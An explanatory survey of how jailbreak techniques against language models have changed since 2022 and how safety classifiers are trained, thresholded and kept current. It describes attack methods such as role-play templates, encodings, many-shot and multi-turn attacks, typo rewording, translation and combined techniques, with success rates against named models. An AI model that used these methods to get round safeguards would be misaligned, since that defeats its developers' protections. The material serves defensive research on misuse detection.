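# How the prompting techniques used to misuse AI models change, and how safety classifiers are kept current

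## Jailbreaks, safety classifiers and the cost of labels

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Because training alone does not stop jailbreaks, some developers also run *safety classifiers*. These are automated systems, either separate from the main model or attached to it, that label prompts or answers as allowed or blocked. A classifier learns from correctly labeled examples. Those examples become outdated as people invent new jailbreaks and find new ordinary uses for the models, and labeling new ones takes people time.

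### Templates and payloads

Many jailbreaks have two parts. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious prompt as a *payload*, the harmful request, joined to an *exploit*, the surrounding text meant to stop the model from refusing. An exploit with an empty slot for the request is a *template*, which other people can reuse by pasting in a different payload. Each template uses a *technique*, an idea shared by a whole family of jailbreaks, such as role-play or encoding. Blocking one exact prompt therefore achieves little, since the same template works with other payloads and the same technique can produce other templates.

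Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from *universal jailbreaks*, which unlock a wide range of harmful ones. There is no agreed threshold for how wide that range must be. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) requires a universal jailbreak to work on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain", while *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks because a novice needs help with many steps and cannot check the answers, so a single successful reply is not much use.

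A jailbreak can also get past a model's safeguards and still produce poor answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one jailbreak and to 49% with the other. So the *attack success rate*, the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain the forbidden help, depends partly on how strictly the tester grades the answers.

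### Where classifiers sit

An input classifier scores the prompt before the main model replies. An output classifier scores the answer while the model is still writing it, and stops it if the score gets too high. Sharma and colleagues used both. The model without classifiers refused 14% of the jailbreak attempts held out of the training data, and the model with both classifiers refused over 95%.

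Each of these classifiers checks only half of the conversation. A user can scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text, or get the model to answer in disguised wording that makes sense only alongside the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found both weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier system and replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt as the answer is generated. Red-teamers, whom the company paid to attack the system, found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, though two is a small count and the two systems guarded different models. The exchange classifier also needed about 50% more computation.

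A *probe* is a small classifier that takes the main model's activations as input. Activations are numbers the model already computes to produce each word, so running the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues built a production system in which a probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the scores from the probe and the larger classifier.

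After blocking a request, some systems show a refusal, while Anthropic's Fable 5 hands the request to a less capable model. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether the main model or a classifier made the decision. *RefusalBench*, a May 2026 comparison of 19 models on biology prompts, attributes the high refusal rate of Anthropic's models mostly to how users access them rather than to the models' weights. Its evidence is that 99.8% of those models' strict refusals carried the same policy code.

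This separation makes frequent updating possible. Retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, and Piet and colleagues note that its safety training often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more. Their classifier was a fine-tuned model of 3 billion parameters, small enough to train on one GPU, and they retrained it every week. Changing the classifier also does not affect the main model's other abilities, so there is less to retest.

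### Thresholds and error rates

A classifier usually gives each item a score, and the developer picks a *threshold* τ. The system blocks an item x when

score(x) ≥ τ.

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the classifier blocks. A clear example of a false positive is the question "What is protein?", which made Fable 5 switch to a weaker model in June 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The *true positive rate* is the share of harmful items that the classifier blocks. The harmful items it misses are false negatives.

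Lowering τ raises both rates. Developers sometimes do this so that fewer harmful requests get through, even though the classifier then also blocks more requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these blocked requests a *safety margin*.

Either rate alone is nearly meaningless, since a system that blocks everything has a perfect true positive rate. Nine of the models on the *RefusalBench* leaderboard each refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but they refuse between 3% and 91% of harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore combines refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones in a single score, with more weight on the refusals.

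The false positive rate also depends on which harmless items the tester chooses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect cyberattack requests. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts and 14% of harmless questions about computer security. A single published rate may not show that a classifier flags harmless requests from some users, here security professionals and students, much more often than others.

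*AUROC* measures how well a classifier's scores rank items, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing classifiers, but it can make them look better than they are. For example, if a classifier scores 1% of harmless prompts above every jailbreak and ranks everything else correctly, its AUROC is 0.99, but it catches no jailbreaks at a threshold that blocks only 0.1% of harmless prompts. For this reason, Piet and colleagues report the true positive rate at a fixed, very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

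### A million prompts a day

The standard is this strict because harmless prompts far outnumber jailbreaks. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, including 1,000 jailbreaks, and we compare two classifiers that both catch 99% of the jailbreaks.

| | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks blocked | 990 | 990 |
| Jailbreaks missed | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | 999 | 9,990 |
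| Share of blocks that are jailbreaks | 50% | 9% |
| Hours to check every block by hand, at 30 seconds each | 17 | 92 |

When attacks are rare, even a 1% false positive rate can mean that ten of every eleven blocks affect someone who did nothing wrong. This is why Kramár and colleagues count a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they choose thresholds.

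Deployed systems operate in this range. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to refusals on real traffic, which would be 3,800 a day in this example. The later system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05%, which would be 500 a day. That is fewer than the example's 1,000 jailbreaks, so if the system catches most jailbreak attempts involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, those attempts must be rarer than one prompt in a thousand. When attacks are rarer, a larger share of blocks are mistaken. With 100 jailbreaks a day instead of 1,000, only about one in eleven prompts blocked by even the classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate would be a jailbreak.

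At 30 seconds a prompt, labelling all the traffic by hand would take about 8,300 hours a day, the work of more than a thousand people on eight-hour shifts. Checking only the prompts that the better classifier blocked would take 17 hours, which a company could afford. But this would miss the 10 jailbreaks that got through, which are the most useful for training the classifier. Those 10 are among some 998,000 allowed prompts, so a person reading allowed prompts at random would need about 830 hours to find one.

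Thirty seconds may also be too low an estimate, and labels from one project do not necessarily suit another. Piet and colleagues started with 2,674 distinct prompts that an earlier collection had labelled as jailbreaks, but that collection was not designed for training detectors. After keyword searches and a good deal of manual review, they judged only 938 of the prompts to be universal jailbreaks. Many of the others were single-purpose role-play stories, and some were either harmful requests with no jailbreak or instructions to the user on how to use a jailbreak.

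### Four changes that make a classifier outdated

New techniques are the obvious threat to a classifier, which misses more jailbreaks when it hasn't been trained on anything like them. Piet and colleagues observed this when they trained a detector once and did not update it. Developers can fix the problem by finding examples of the new technique and training on them, which can be done quickly. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier within weeks that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests than the old one.

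Harmless use also changes, and this raises the false positive rate even when nobody is attacking. One probe design from Kramár and colleagues flagged about 1% of short, ordinary coding prompts, but 82% when long codebases were attached to prompts from the same set, because it had never trained on inputs of that length. In such cases the classifier needs new harmless examples or a new threshold. Harmless examples are easy to collect because nearly all traffic is harmless, but at such low error rates, even a few mislabeled jailbreaks can distort the measured false positive rate. Piet and colleagues took their harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They examined 1,200 suspicious cases by hand and found 54 jailbreaks alongside 19,650 harmless prompts. If those 54 had stayed labeled as harmless, a perfect classifier would have appeared to have a false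 positive rate of 0.27%, nearly three times the rate at which they wanted to test.

A new policy on what is forbidden changes the correct labels while the prompts stay the same. This differs from *drift*, which is a change over time in the inputs a classifier receives or in the model whose internal state it reads. Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label for a given prompt never changes, which is reasonable for their data but fails when the policy changes. For example, Fable 5's classifiers blocked requests to find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version is allowed to find vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. Every stored example of a vulnerability search now has the wrong label, and collecting more recent traffic does not correct it. The developer has to rewrite the rules and then relabel the old examples or generate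 new ones. Anthropic did this for biology in the summer of 2026. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's *constitution* (the written rules on what to block and allow), made new training data from it and retrained the classifier.

Last, the developer may replace the main model. A classifier that reads only text can still be used, although the new model may word its answers differently or fall for different jailbreaks. A classifier that reads the model's internal activations is more likely to fail, because the same prompt now produces different activations. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, found that small disturbances to the activations could make such a classifier no better than guessing, though they simulated the disturbances and did not compare two real model versions. If the policy has not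 changed, the old labels are still valid, so the developer can run the labelled texts through the new model and retrain the classifier on the resulting activations without new human judgements.

Often it has. Fable 5.1 was a new model and brought a new policy with it, and new techniques do not wait for a release. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends testing every update on two sets of requests: a fixed one, to compare versions, and a fresh one, to see how the system copes with changed inputs. For the comparison it proposes a simple statistic,

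D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

the probability that versions t and t+1 treat the same request differently, for instance that one answers and the other declines. Computing D takes no labels. A person then has to judge only the requests on which the two versions disagree, but a jailbreak that both versions miss never comes up for review.

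## 2022 to 2024: Why the techniques that work keep changing

### Filters built from human labels

A few months before ChatGPT's release, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI built a filter for the text going into and out of its models. The filter was a small GPT model trained on examples that people had labelled. It gave a separate score for each of eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and the most severe kinds of sexual, hateful and violent content.

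Labelled data from other sources was a poor substitute for labelled examples of OpenAI's own traffic. Text in that traffic was longer than the posts in public datasets, and it often contained worked examples for the model to imitate. The classifiers were scored on AUPRC, which measures how well a classifier picks out rare items, with 1 being perfect. On self-harm, a classifier trained on public data scored 0.063. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's traffic raised it to 0.621.

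But harmful items were so rare in that traffic that labelling random samples wasted nearly all the effort. Among the prompts OpenAI sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. A person would have to read about 5,900 random prompts, on average, to find one hateful threat.

Markov and colleagues therefore used *active learning*, in which the classifier's own scores help to decide what people label. Each round had four steps.

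1. Draw a large random sample of recent traffic, mask personal information, and score every item with the current classifier.
2. Pick a small part of it in three ways: some items at random, some with scores above a threshold, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. Rebalance the selection so that no one source dominates. A source with 100 times as many items as another gets only ten times the weight.
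4. Have people label the selected items, add them to the training data, retrain the classifier and start again.

The OpenAI team compared three rounds of active learning with three rounds of random selection, starting both from the same number of labelled public examples. In each round, people labelled about 2,000 of 500,000 scored items. With random selection, 3.4% of the labelled items were harmful, or about 68 in 2,000. With active learning, about 40% were harmful, or about 800 in 2,000. Active learning also found about 13 hateful threats per 2,000 labels, while random selection found fewer than one. The classifier improved more with active learning in every category.

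People still had to label some data in every round, and they made mistakes. The team looked for these mistakes by splitting the training data in half, training a classifier on each half, and using each one to score the other half. Auditors checked a sample of the items where the classifier and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of the sample had the wrong label, people relabelled all the disputed items.

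This loop's weak point is that it relies on the scores of the classifier it is meant to improve. If someone disguises a harmful request so well that the classifier scores it near zero, the request is neither above the threshold nor near 0.5. A human will see it only if the random part of the selection picks it, and the odds of that are as poor as before. Markov and colleagues knew that their filter handled typing errors and deliberate disguises badly. Only about 5% of its training examples were in languages other than English. They relied on staff attacking each new version by hand to find other gaps, which they said would not scale.

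### The first template collections

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and people began sharing jailbreaks for it within weeks. In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, identifying most of them by their tags and titles on the platforms. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (word fragments), about one and a half times the length of the ordinary prompts.

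Many were copies of each other with small changes. The researchers found 131 groups with similar wording, 11 of which had nine or more members. The earliest of the large groups asked ChatGPT to play a character that no rules applied to. It first appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, had variants on other forums and Discord servers a month later, and stopped spreading after October. Templates usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. From September 2023, though, the websites supplied over 75% of new jailbreaks each month. By then JailbreakChat, one of the best-known sites, where users voted on templates, had stopped updating, so anyone who relied on it would have missed the change.

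Shen and colleagues then tried these templates against GPT-3.5, using 390 questions that OpenAI's policy prohibited, and checked how much OpenAI's public filter helped. The templates got an answer 68.5% of the time on average. The filter would have lowered this by 9.1 percentage points. The reduction was largest for questions about physical harm (19.2 points) and hate (14.8 points), and much smaller for malware and fraud (4.9 points each). Shen and colleagues suspect the filter's training data was too limited. Another likely reason is that the filter had no categories for malware or fraud.

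The templates account for only part of the 68.5%, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without one. Some of the questions were about legal advice and political lobbying, which the model readily answered. On questions about illegal activity, the templates raised the share it answered from 5% to 52%.

### Developers train models on known templates

Once a template is public, the developer can collect it and train the next model to refuse it. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) found signs of this when they tried 30 attack methods, most of which they devised themselves, on 32 harmful requests. A popular role-play template worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 but on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic appears to have trained to refuse harmful role-play. Claude also refused a harmless control question when it was placed inside such templates, so the template alone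 was enough to trigger a refusal.

Claude was still vulnerable, because for each of the 32 requests at least one of the other attacks succeeded. An attacker who noticed that role-play had stopped working only had to switch to another technique.

OpenAI's updates to GPT-3.5 show a similar effect over time. Shen and colleagues ran the same templates on three 2023 versions of the model and measured how often each version answered.

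| GPT-3.5 version | No template | Widely shared templates, average | Widely shared templates, best | Less common templates, average | Less common templates, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The November version was much better at refusing prompts that looked like known templates. It even refused to add 1 and 1 when the request came inside such a template, but it was no stricter about the questions themselves. OpenAI had not announced a new safeguard, so Shen and colleagues could only infer that it had added one.

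The safeguard, whatever it was, depended heavily on exact wording. Adding random typos to 10% of the words raised the best template's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Other changes to the wording also worked, and an attacker typically needed fewer than ten tries to beat the original template's success rate. So OpenAI had blocked many templates without blocking the techniques behind them. Anyone who tested the November model only on the March templates would have concluded that jailbreaks were nearly solved.

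GPT-3.5 is now a historical case, and the best current defences, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, take far more than a few rewordings to get past. But the incentive to find new techniques is the same, because once a defence stops the templates in circulation, anyone who still wants an answer has to look for something else.

### The same prompt gets a different answer after an update

Updates whose purpose is unclear to outsiders also change which jailbreaks work. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that the models should not answer directly and asked each one both plainly and inside the role-play template with the most votes on JailbreakChat. They read all the answers themselves.

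| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the plain question | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered inside the template | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

Within three months, the template became less than half as effective against GPT-4 but stayed almost as effective against GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also refused more of the plain questions than before, while GPT-3.5 refused fewer. This was a small test with a single template, but Wei and colleagues got similar results with different questions at about the same time. The template worked on 75% of their requests with GPT-4 and 97% with GPT-3.5.

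Chen and colleagues think OpenAI probably gave GPT-4 a stronger safety layer in June, but their other results suggest that this may not be the whole explanation. GPT-4 had also become worse at following many kinds of instructions, including harmless ones about formatting. When told not to apologise or mention being an AI, it obeyed on 74% of sensitive questions in March but only 19% in June. A jailbreak template is a set of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less closely will be harder to jailbreak with one. If that was part of the cause, a later update that repaired GPT-4's instruction following could have made the old template effective again.

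A template that fails today may work on the next version of the model, and anyone who has deleted it from their collection can't test whether it does.

### New abilities open routes that safety training did not cover

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the refusal against the rest. The training method behind GPT-4's predecessor InstructGPT makes the conflict visible. In simplified form, it maximises

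reward − β · (distance from the original model) + γ · (fit to ordinary text),

where β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. The reward covers both helpfulness and safety. The remaining terms keep the model close to what it learned before safety training, when it had no reason to refuse anything. A bigger model trained in the same way still has to trade these goals against each other.

One set of rules about how the answer had to be worded got GPT-4 to give harmful answers to 25% of the requests. When the researchers reversed the rules and changed nothing else, it gave none. The rules were harmless in themselves, but GPT-4's tendency to obey them made it less likely to refuse.

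The other reason is *mismatched generalisation*. A model learns from an enormous range of text, but safety training covers a much smaller range of prompts, so the model can understand some kinds of input on which it never learned to refuse. Encoding is the clearest example. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no intelligible answer to 91% of the requests in one common encoding, and the attack worked on 3% of them. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and the attack worked on 34%. GPT-4 was still vulnerable to the popular role-play template, but less so than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

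Combining techniques widens the gap. The strongest attack in *Jailbroken* combined several simple techniques and succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude, although none of the techniques came close to that alone. A developer can't train against each combination separately, since even ten techniques give 1,013 combinations of two or more. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) took up the idea and reported support for it from attacks combining techniques that the defences could stop individually.

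Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, so their explanation of these failures is a hypothesis that fits the results. It has become the standard explanation, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the specific reasons for the failures as insufficiently understood. That paper tried to refine the hypothesis by examining which domains of language each stage of training covers.

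Models have gained many abilities since 2023, and most of them have given attackers something to work with.

**Long inputs.** A model that accepts book-length prompts can be given a very large number of examples at once. By 2024 researchers had described many-shot jailbreaking, which uses such examples to influence the model's next answer. Attackers can also use long conversations to approach a request over several turns. *SoK* (2026), a review that tested models released from 2023 to 2025, found that advanced multi-turn attacks and attacks that combine techniques still succeeded more than half the time.

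Translating a jailbreak can make it more or less effective. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) had people translate 363 attack prompts from English into Mexican Spanish. With text-only prompts, the success rate fell from 17.7% to 10.5% against GPT-5 but rose from 30.5% to 36.4% against Alibaba's Qwen Omni. Role-play was much less effective in Spanish, while visually explicit attacks became somewhat more effective. They suggest that safety training on mostly English feedback left the models especially sensitive to English rhetoric, though they had no access to the training data. They also cite earlier work in which translating prompts into languages with little training data sharply raised success rates.

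A model that accepts images can receive part of a request as a picture, which text-based safety training never dealt with. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) traced attacks on such models to the same two failures, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

**Reasoning.** Reasoning can help a model resist jailbreaks, but it also helps a model do good work under a complicated jailbreak. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, was one of the two most resistant models in *SoK*, and the review partly attributes this to reasoning about whether to refuse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort.

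**Tools.** A model with tools reads web pages and files, so instructions can reach it in text the user did not type. It can also carry out a task in many steps, and each step may look ordinary to a classifier that sees only that step.

These abilities create a problem for classifiers as well as for the main model. Wei and colleagues argued that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, because a filter cannot flag a request written in an encoding it cannot decode. If they are right, it is hard to rely on a small classifier, even though it takes little compute to retrain every week. Probes may avoid part of this problem because they use the activations of the main model, which can interpret the disguised request. But a probe still has to learn to recognize the activations that the new kind of input produces.

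### Users discover and share what works

Most people who post jailbreaks are amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that Shen and colleagues found sharing them, 632 did so only once. Twenty-eight accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active user refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers between February and October 2023, and quickly adapted templates written for GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

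With so many people trying templates and sharing the results, the ones that work are found and kept. Users discussed in the comments which templates worked. About nine in ten of the 131 groups of templates stayed small, shared by an average of two accounts over 42 days. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days, probably because people copied and modified templates that had proved effective. Copying and modifying soon turns one successful template into dozens of slightly different ones, some of which will get past a defence that recognises only the original.

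Users also seem to respond to releases. The average length of new jailbreaks peaked in June, September and November 2023, the months in which OpenAI released more capable versions of ChatGPT with better security. This suggests that people reworked their templates when the old ones stopped working, though the evidence is a correlation over a single year. The extra length may not have helped, because Shen and colleagues found no significant link between a template's length and its success.

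Writing jailbreaks takes less skill than one might expect. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied 92 people from various fields as they wrote jailbreaks, and used the findings to build a prototype that generates them automatically. Wei and colleagues had already used language models to write parts of their attacks. Automation lets one person try far more variants than a forum of hobbyists could, and the models that write them keep improving.

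Public collections show only part of this activity. The members of one Discord group asked each other not to post their templates elsewhere, to avoid detection. The group's jailbreaks took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. A developer who watched only public sites would have been more than three months behind and would never have seen the jailbreaks that nobody leaked.

### Harmless requests come to resemble harmful ones

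Ordinary users keep finding new uses for models too, and some of these closely resemble jailbreaks. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts about games, players and stories. These ordinary prompts asked ChatGPT to play a character, as many jailbreaks do. A classifier that learns to associate role-play with misuse will block people who only want a story, but one that learns to ignore role-play will miss a common jailbreak technique.

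The same difficulty is sharper in computer security. A programmer who asks a model to find a flaw in a program and show that it can be triggered may be fixing their own code or preparing to attack someone else's. The two requests often have the same text and differ only in who owns the program. As programmers hand more of their debugging to models, a larger share of harmless traffic concerns security. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts and 14% of harmless security questions. If security questions went from 1% to 10% of such traffic, the model's overall false positive rate would rise from about 0.4% to 1.7%, with no change in the classifier or in any single prompt.

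Better training examples can sometimes help a classifier distinguish harmless text from harmful text that resembles it. An early version of OpenAI's 2022 filter rated the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues corrected this with pairs of artificial sentences that made the same insulting statement about a group of people and about an object, such as a blanket. The classifier could learn from these pairs that neither the insult nor the name of the group was enough to make a sentence hateful. Its AUPRC on hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551 with the new examples.

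That worked because the sentence contained the information needed to tell the two cases apart. For security debugging, that information is often missing from the prompt, and no number of examples will supply it. The developer has to decide which requests to allow, and accept that some of those decisions will be wrong. Attackers then have good reason to imitate the kinds of requests the developer allows.

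### Are newer models safer?

Newer models are not consistently harder to misuse. Shang and Wei (2025), in *Evolving Security in LLMs*, tested ten models from 2023 and 2024, using four attack methods with 500 prompts each. Meta's Llama 2 resisted all four better than the newer Llama 3.1 of similar size. Successive versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model were about equally vulnerable. GPT-4 Turbo resisted three of the methods better than GPT-3.5 Turbo but was more vulnerable to the fourth, an automated method that generates many variants of a template. Model size made no consistent difference within the Llama family.

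Shang and Wei suggest that the developers put usefulness first. Meta, for example, wanted Llama 3 to be less quick to refuse, which may have let some harmful requests through. This explanation is a guess. The study did not measure how often each model refused harmless questions, so Llama 2 may have looked safe partly because it refused more of everything.

The choice of grader may also have affected these results. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, point out that the same jailbreak method can have very different success rates across studies because they grade answers differently. Shang and Wei used GPT-4o mini to judge whether an answer was unsafe in any way. Huang and colleagues first remove the irrelevant text that jailbreaks tend to produce, then count an attack as successful only if the remaining answer is complete and addresses the original question. A vaguely improper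 but useless answer would therefore count as a successful attack under Shang and Wei's standard but not under Huang and colleagues'.

Ford and colleagues at the data-labelling firm Appen made the most direct recent comparison. They took the 363 attack scenarios from an earlier Appen study and tried them on the successors of that study's models. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with an image. An attack counted as a success if human raters found the answer even mildly harmful.

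| English prompts | Text only, older model | Text only, newer model | With image, older model | With image, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 30.1% | 17.7% | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 63.6% | 55.4% | 61.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31.9% | 30.5% | 45.4% | 31.9% |

All four newer models resisted text attacks better than their predecessors, GPT-5 by a wide margin. Against image attacks, the models from Mistral and Alibaba improved, but those from OpenAI and Anthropic got worse, and attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5 as on GPT-4o. Ford and colleagues report that the overall success rate against the GPT models fell from 19.2% to 14.7%, but the newer figure includes Spanish prompts, on which GPT-5 did better. In English alone, the rate fell only to about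 18%, because the worse results on images offset most of the improvement on text.

Even the improvements may be somewhat overstated. Red-teamers wrote these prompts for the earlier study, before the newer models came out, so the test measures how well the new models handle old attacks and includes none that users have since invented for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The earlier GPT-3.5 results show how differently a model can handle old and new attacks. The November version stopped most of the old templates but failed against light rewordings of them.

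Averages over many attacks hide the same kind of unevenness. In *SoK*, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest average attack success rates, at about 17%, which the review attributes to reasoning, training against attacks and layered defences. Developers added the training and defences deliberately, and a newer model doesn't automatically have them. Attackers have no reason to use the average attack, so the rate that matters is that of the best technique still available against a given version, and finding that technique takes a new search after each release.

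## Late 2024: Blocking a technique after seeing a few examples

Developers can search for the best remaining technique themselves, or they can react quickly once attackers find it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued for reacting quickly. A developer would watch for jailbreaks that work and, after seeing one or a few examples, block the whole family of similar jailbreaks, rather than build one defence meant to withstand every jailbreak.

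Fixed defences had a poor record. Attackers had publicly broken many defences for language models within hours of release. In computer vision, researchers had published thousands of papers over a decade on how to stop people from fooling image classifiers, but had made little progress.

Some months earlier, in January 2024, Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* had suggested an automated system that would read jailbreak forums, test the latest reports and generate new training data for classifiers, with a person approving each update. Peng and colleagues built and evaluated the part that turns a known jailbreak into an updated defence.

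### From one jailbreak to a thousand variants

Their procedure works as follows.

1. Find a jailbreak that got a harmful answer.
2. Give it to a language model, which first summarises the strategy and then writes a new prompt that applies the same strategy to a different payload.
3. Repeat this with many payloads, for about 1,000 attempts per strategy.
4. Add harmless prompts and use the whole collection to update the defence.
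5. If the defence has a threshold, reset it so that the system refuses as large a share of prompts as it did before.

Peng and colleagues call the writing of variants *proliferation*. It resembles automated red-teaming, which uses a language model to find new ways to attack another model, but the variants are meant to stay close to a jailbreak that someone has already seen.

It also saves a lot of labelling, because the researchers asked for jailbreaks and label every variant as one without reading it. Six confirmed jailbreaks, one for each of six strategies, became about 6,000 training examples.

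Some of those labels are wrong. One variant was supposed to ask for a weapon but instead asked how to make a neighbourhood warning device out of household items. Peng and colleagues found many variants that didn't match the original request, and they don't mention removing them. The warning-device prompt still contained the jailbreak's wording, so it may have helped the classifier recognise the template. A harmless request without that wording would only train the classifier to block something it should allow.

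### Familiar and altered attacks

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to measure how well this works. It has six attack strategies, each representing a determined attacker. The strategies include encoding a request, hiding it inside an ordinary-looking task, supplying many examples, and approaching the subject over several turns.

Each strategy comes in a familiar form, which the defence has seen, and an unseen, altered form. The altered form might, for instance, use a different encoding or add a second technique. The training prompts, the familiar test and the altered test each used a different set of 100 harmful requests, so a defence could not do well by memorising the requests.

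The researchers ran the attacks on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Meta's prompt classifier Llama Guard 2 served as a *guard*, screening the input to each model. A larger Llama model judged whether an attack had succeeded. The researchers also counted refusals on prompts from WildChat to see how the updates affected ordinary users.

They compared five ways of using the observed jailbreaks and their variants.

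| Defence | What the update does | Altered attacks, compared with familiar ones |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text patterns | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes search patterns, and the system blocks any prompt that matches one | Larger loss of effectiveness |
| Fine-tuned guard | Further training changes the guard itself | Smaller loss |
| Classifier on embeddings | A simple statistical model learns to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts, using lists of numbers that represent their meaning | Larger loss |
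| Guard with retrieved examples | The system shows the guard the five known jailbreaks most similar to each new prompt | Smaller loss |
| Added defensive text | A language model writes a reminder about safety, which the system attaches to similar prompts before the main model reads them | Sometimes more effective |

The fine-tuned guard did best. After seeing one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar attacks and by 93.6% on altered ones.

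Text patterns also cut familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but they worked much less well when the attacks changed. OpenAI's November 2023 safeguard for GPT-3.5 had a similar weakness. Patterns still have some appeal as a stopgap, because a person can read one and delete it if it blocks the wrong prompts.

All five defences increased refusals on WildChat, though the fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 did so only slightly. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, this result probably makes the guard look better than it is. It had most likely never trained on WildChat before, and the update included thousands of harmless WildChat prompts, so it partly learned how to handle this particular dataset.

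The altered attacks test the guard less severely than real attackers would, because the researchers chose the alterations in advance and nobody studied the updated guard to find a way around it. The 15-fold reduction therefore applies to moderate changes in a known strategy. Peng and colleagues expect that attackers who learned how the system adapts might design jailbreaks to exploit it.

### Variety matters more than a stronger generator

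Much of the fine-tuned guard's advantage came from the number of variants it was trained on. Without any variants, the average success rate across familiar and altered attacks was 12%. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants per strategy, it fell to about 1.3%. For the guard trained without variants, the researchers repeated the one observed jailbreak until the training set was as large as the one with variants, so the ninefold difference came from the variety of the data rather than the amount.

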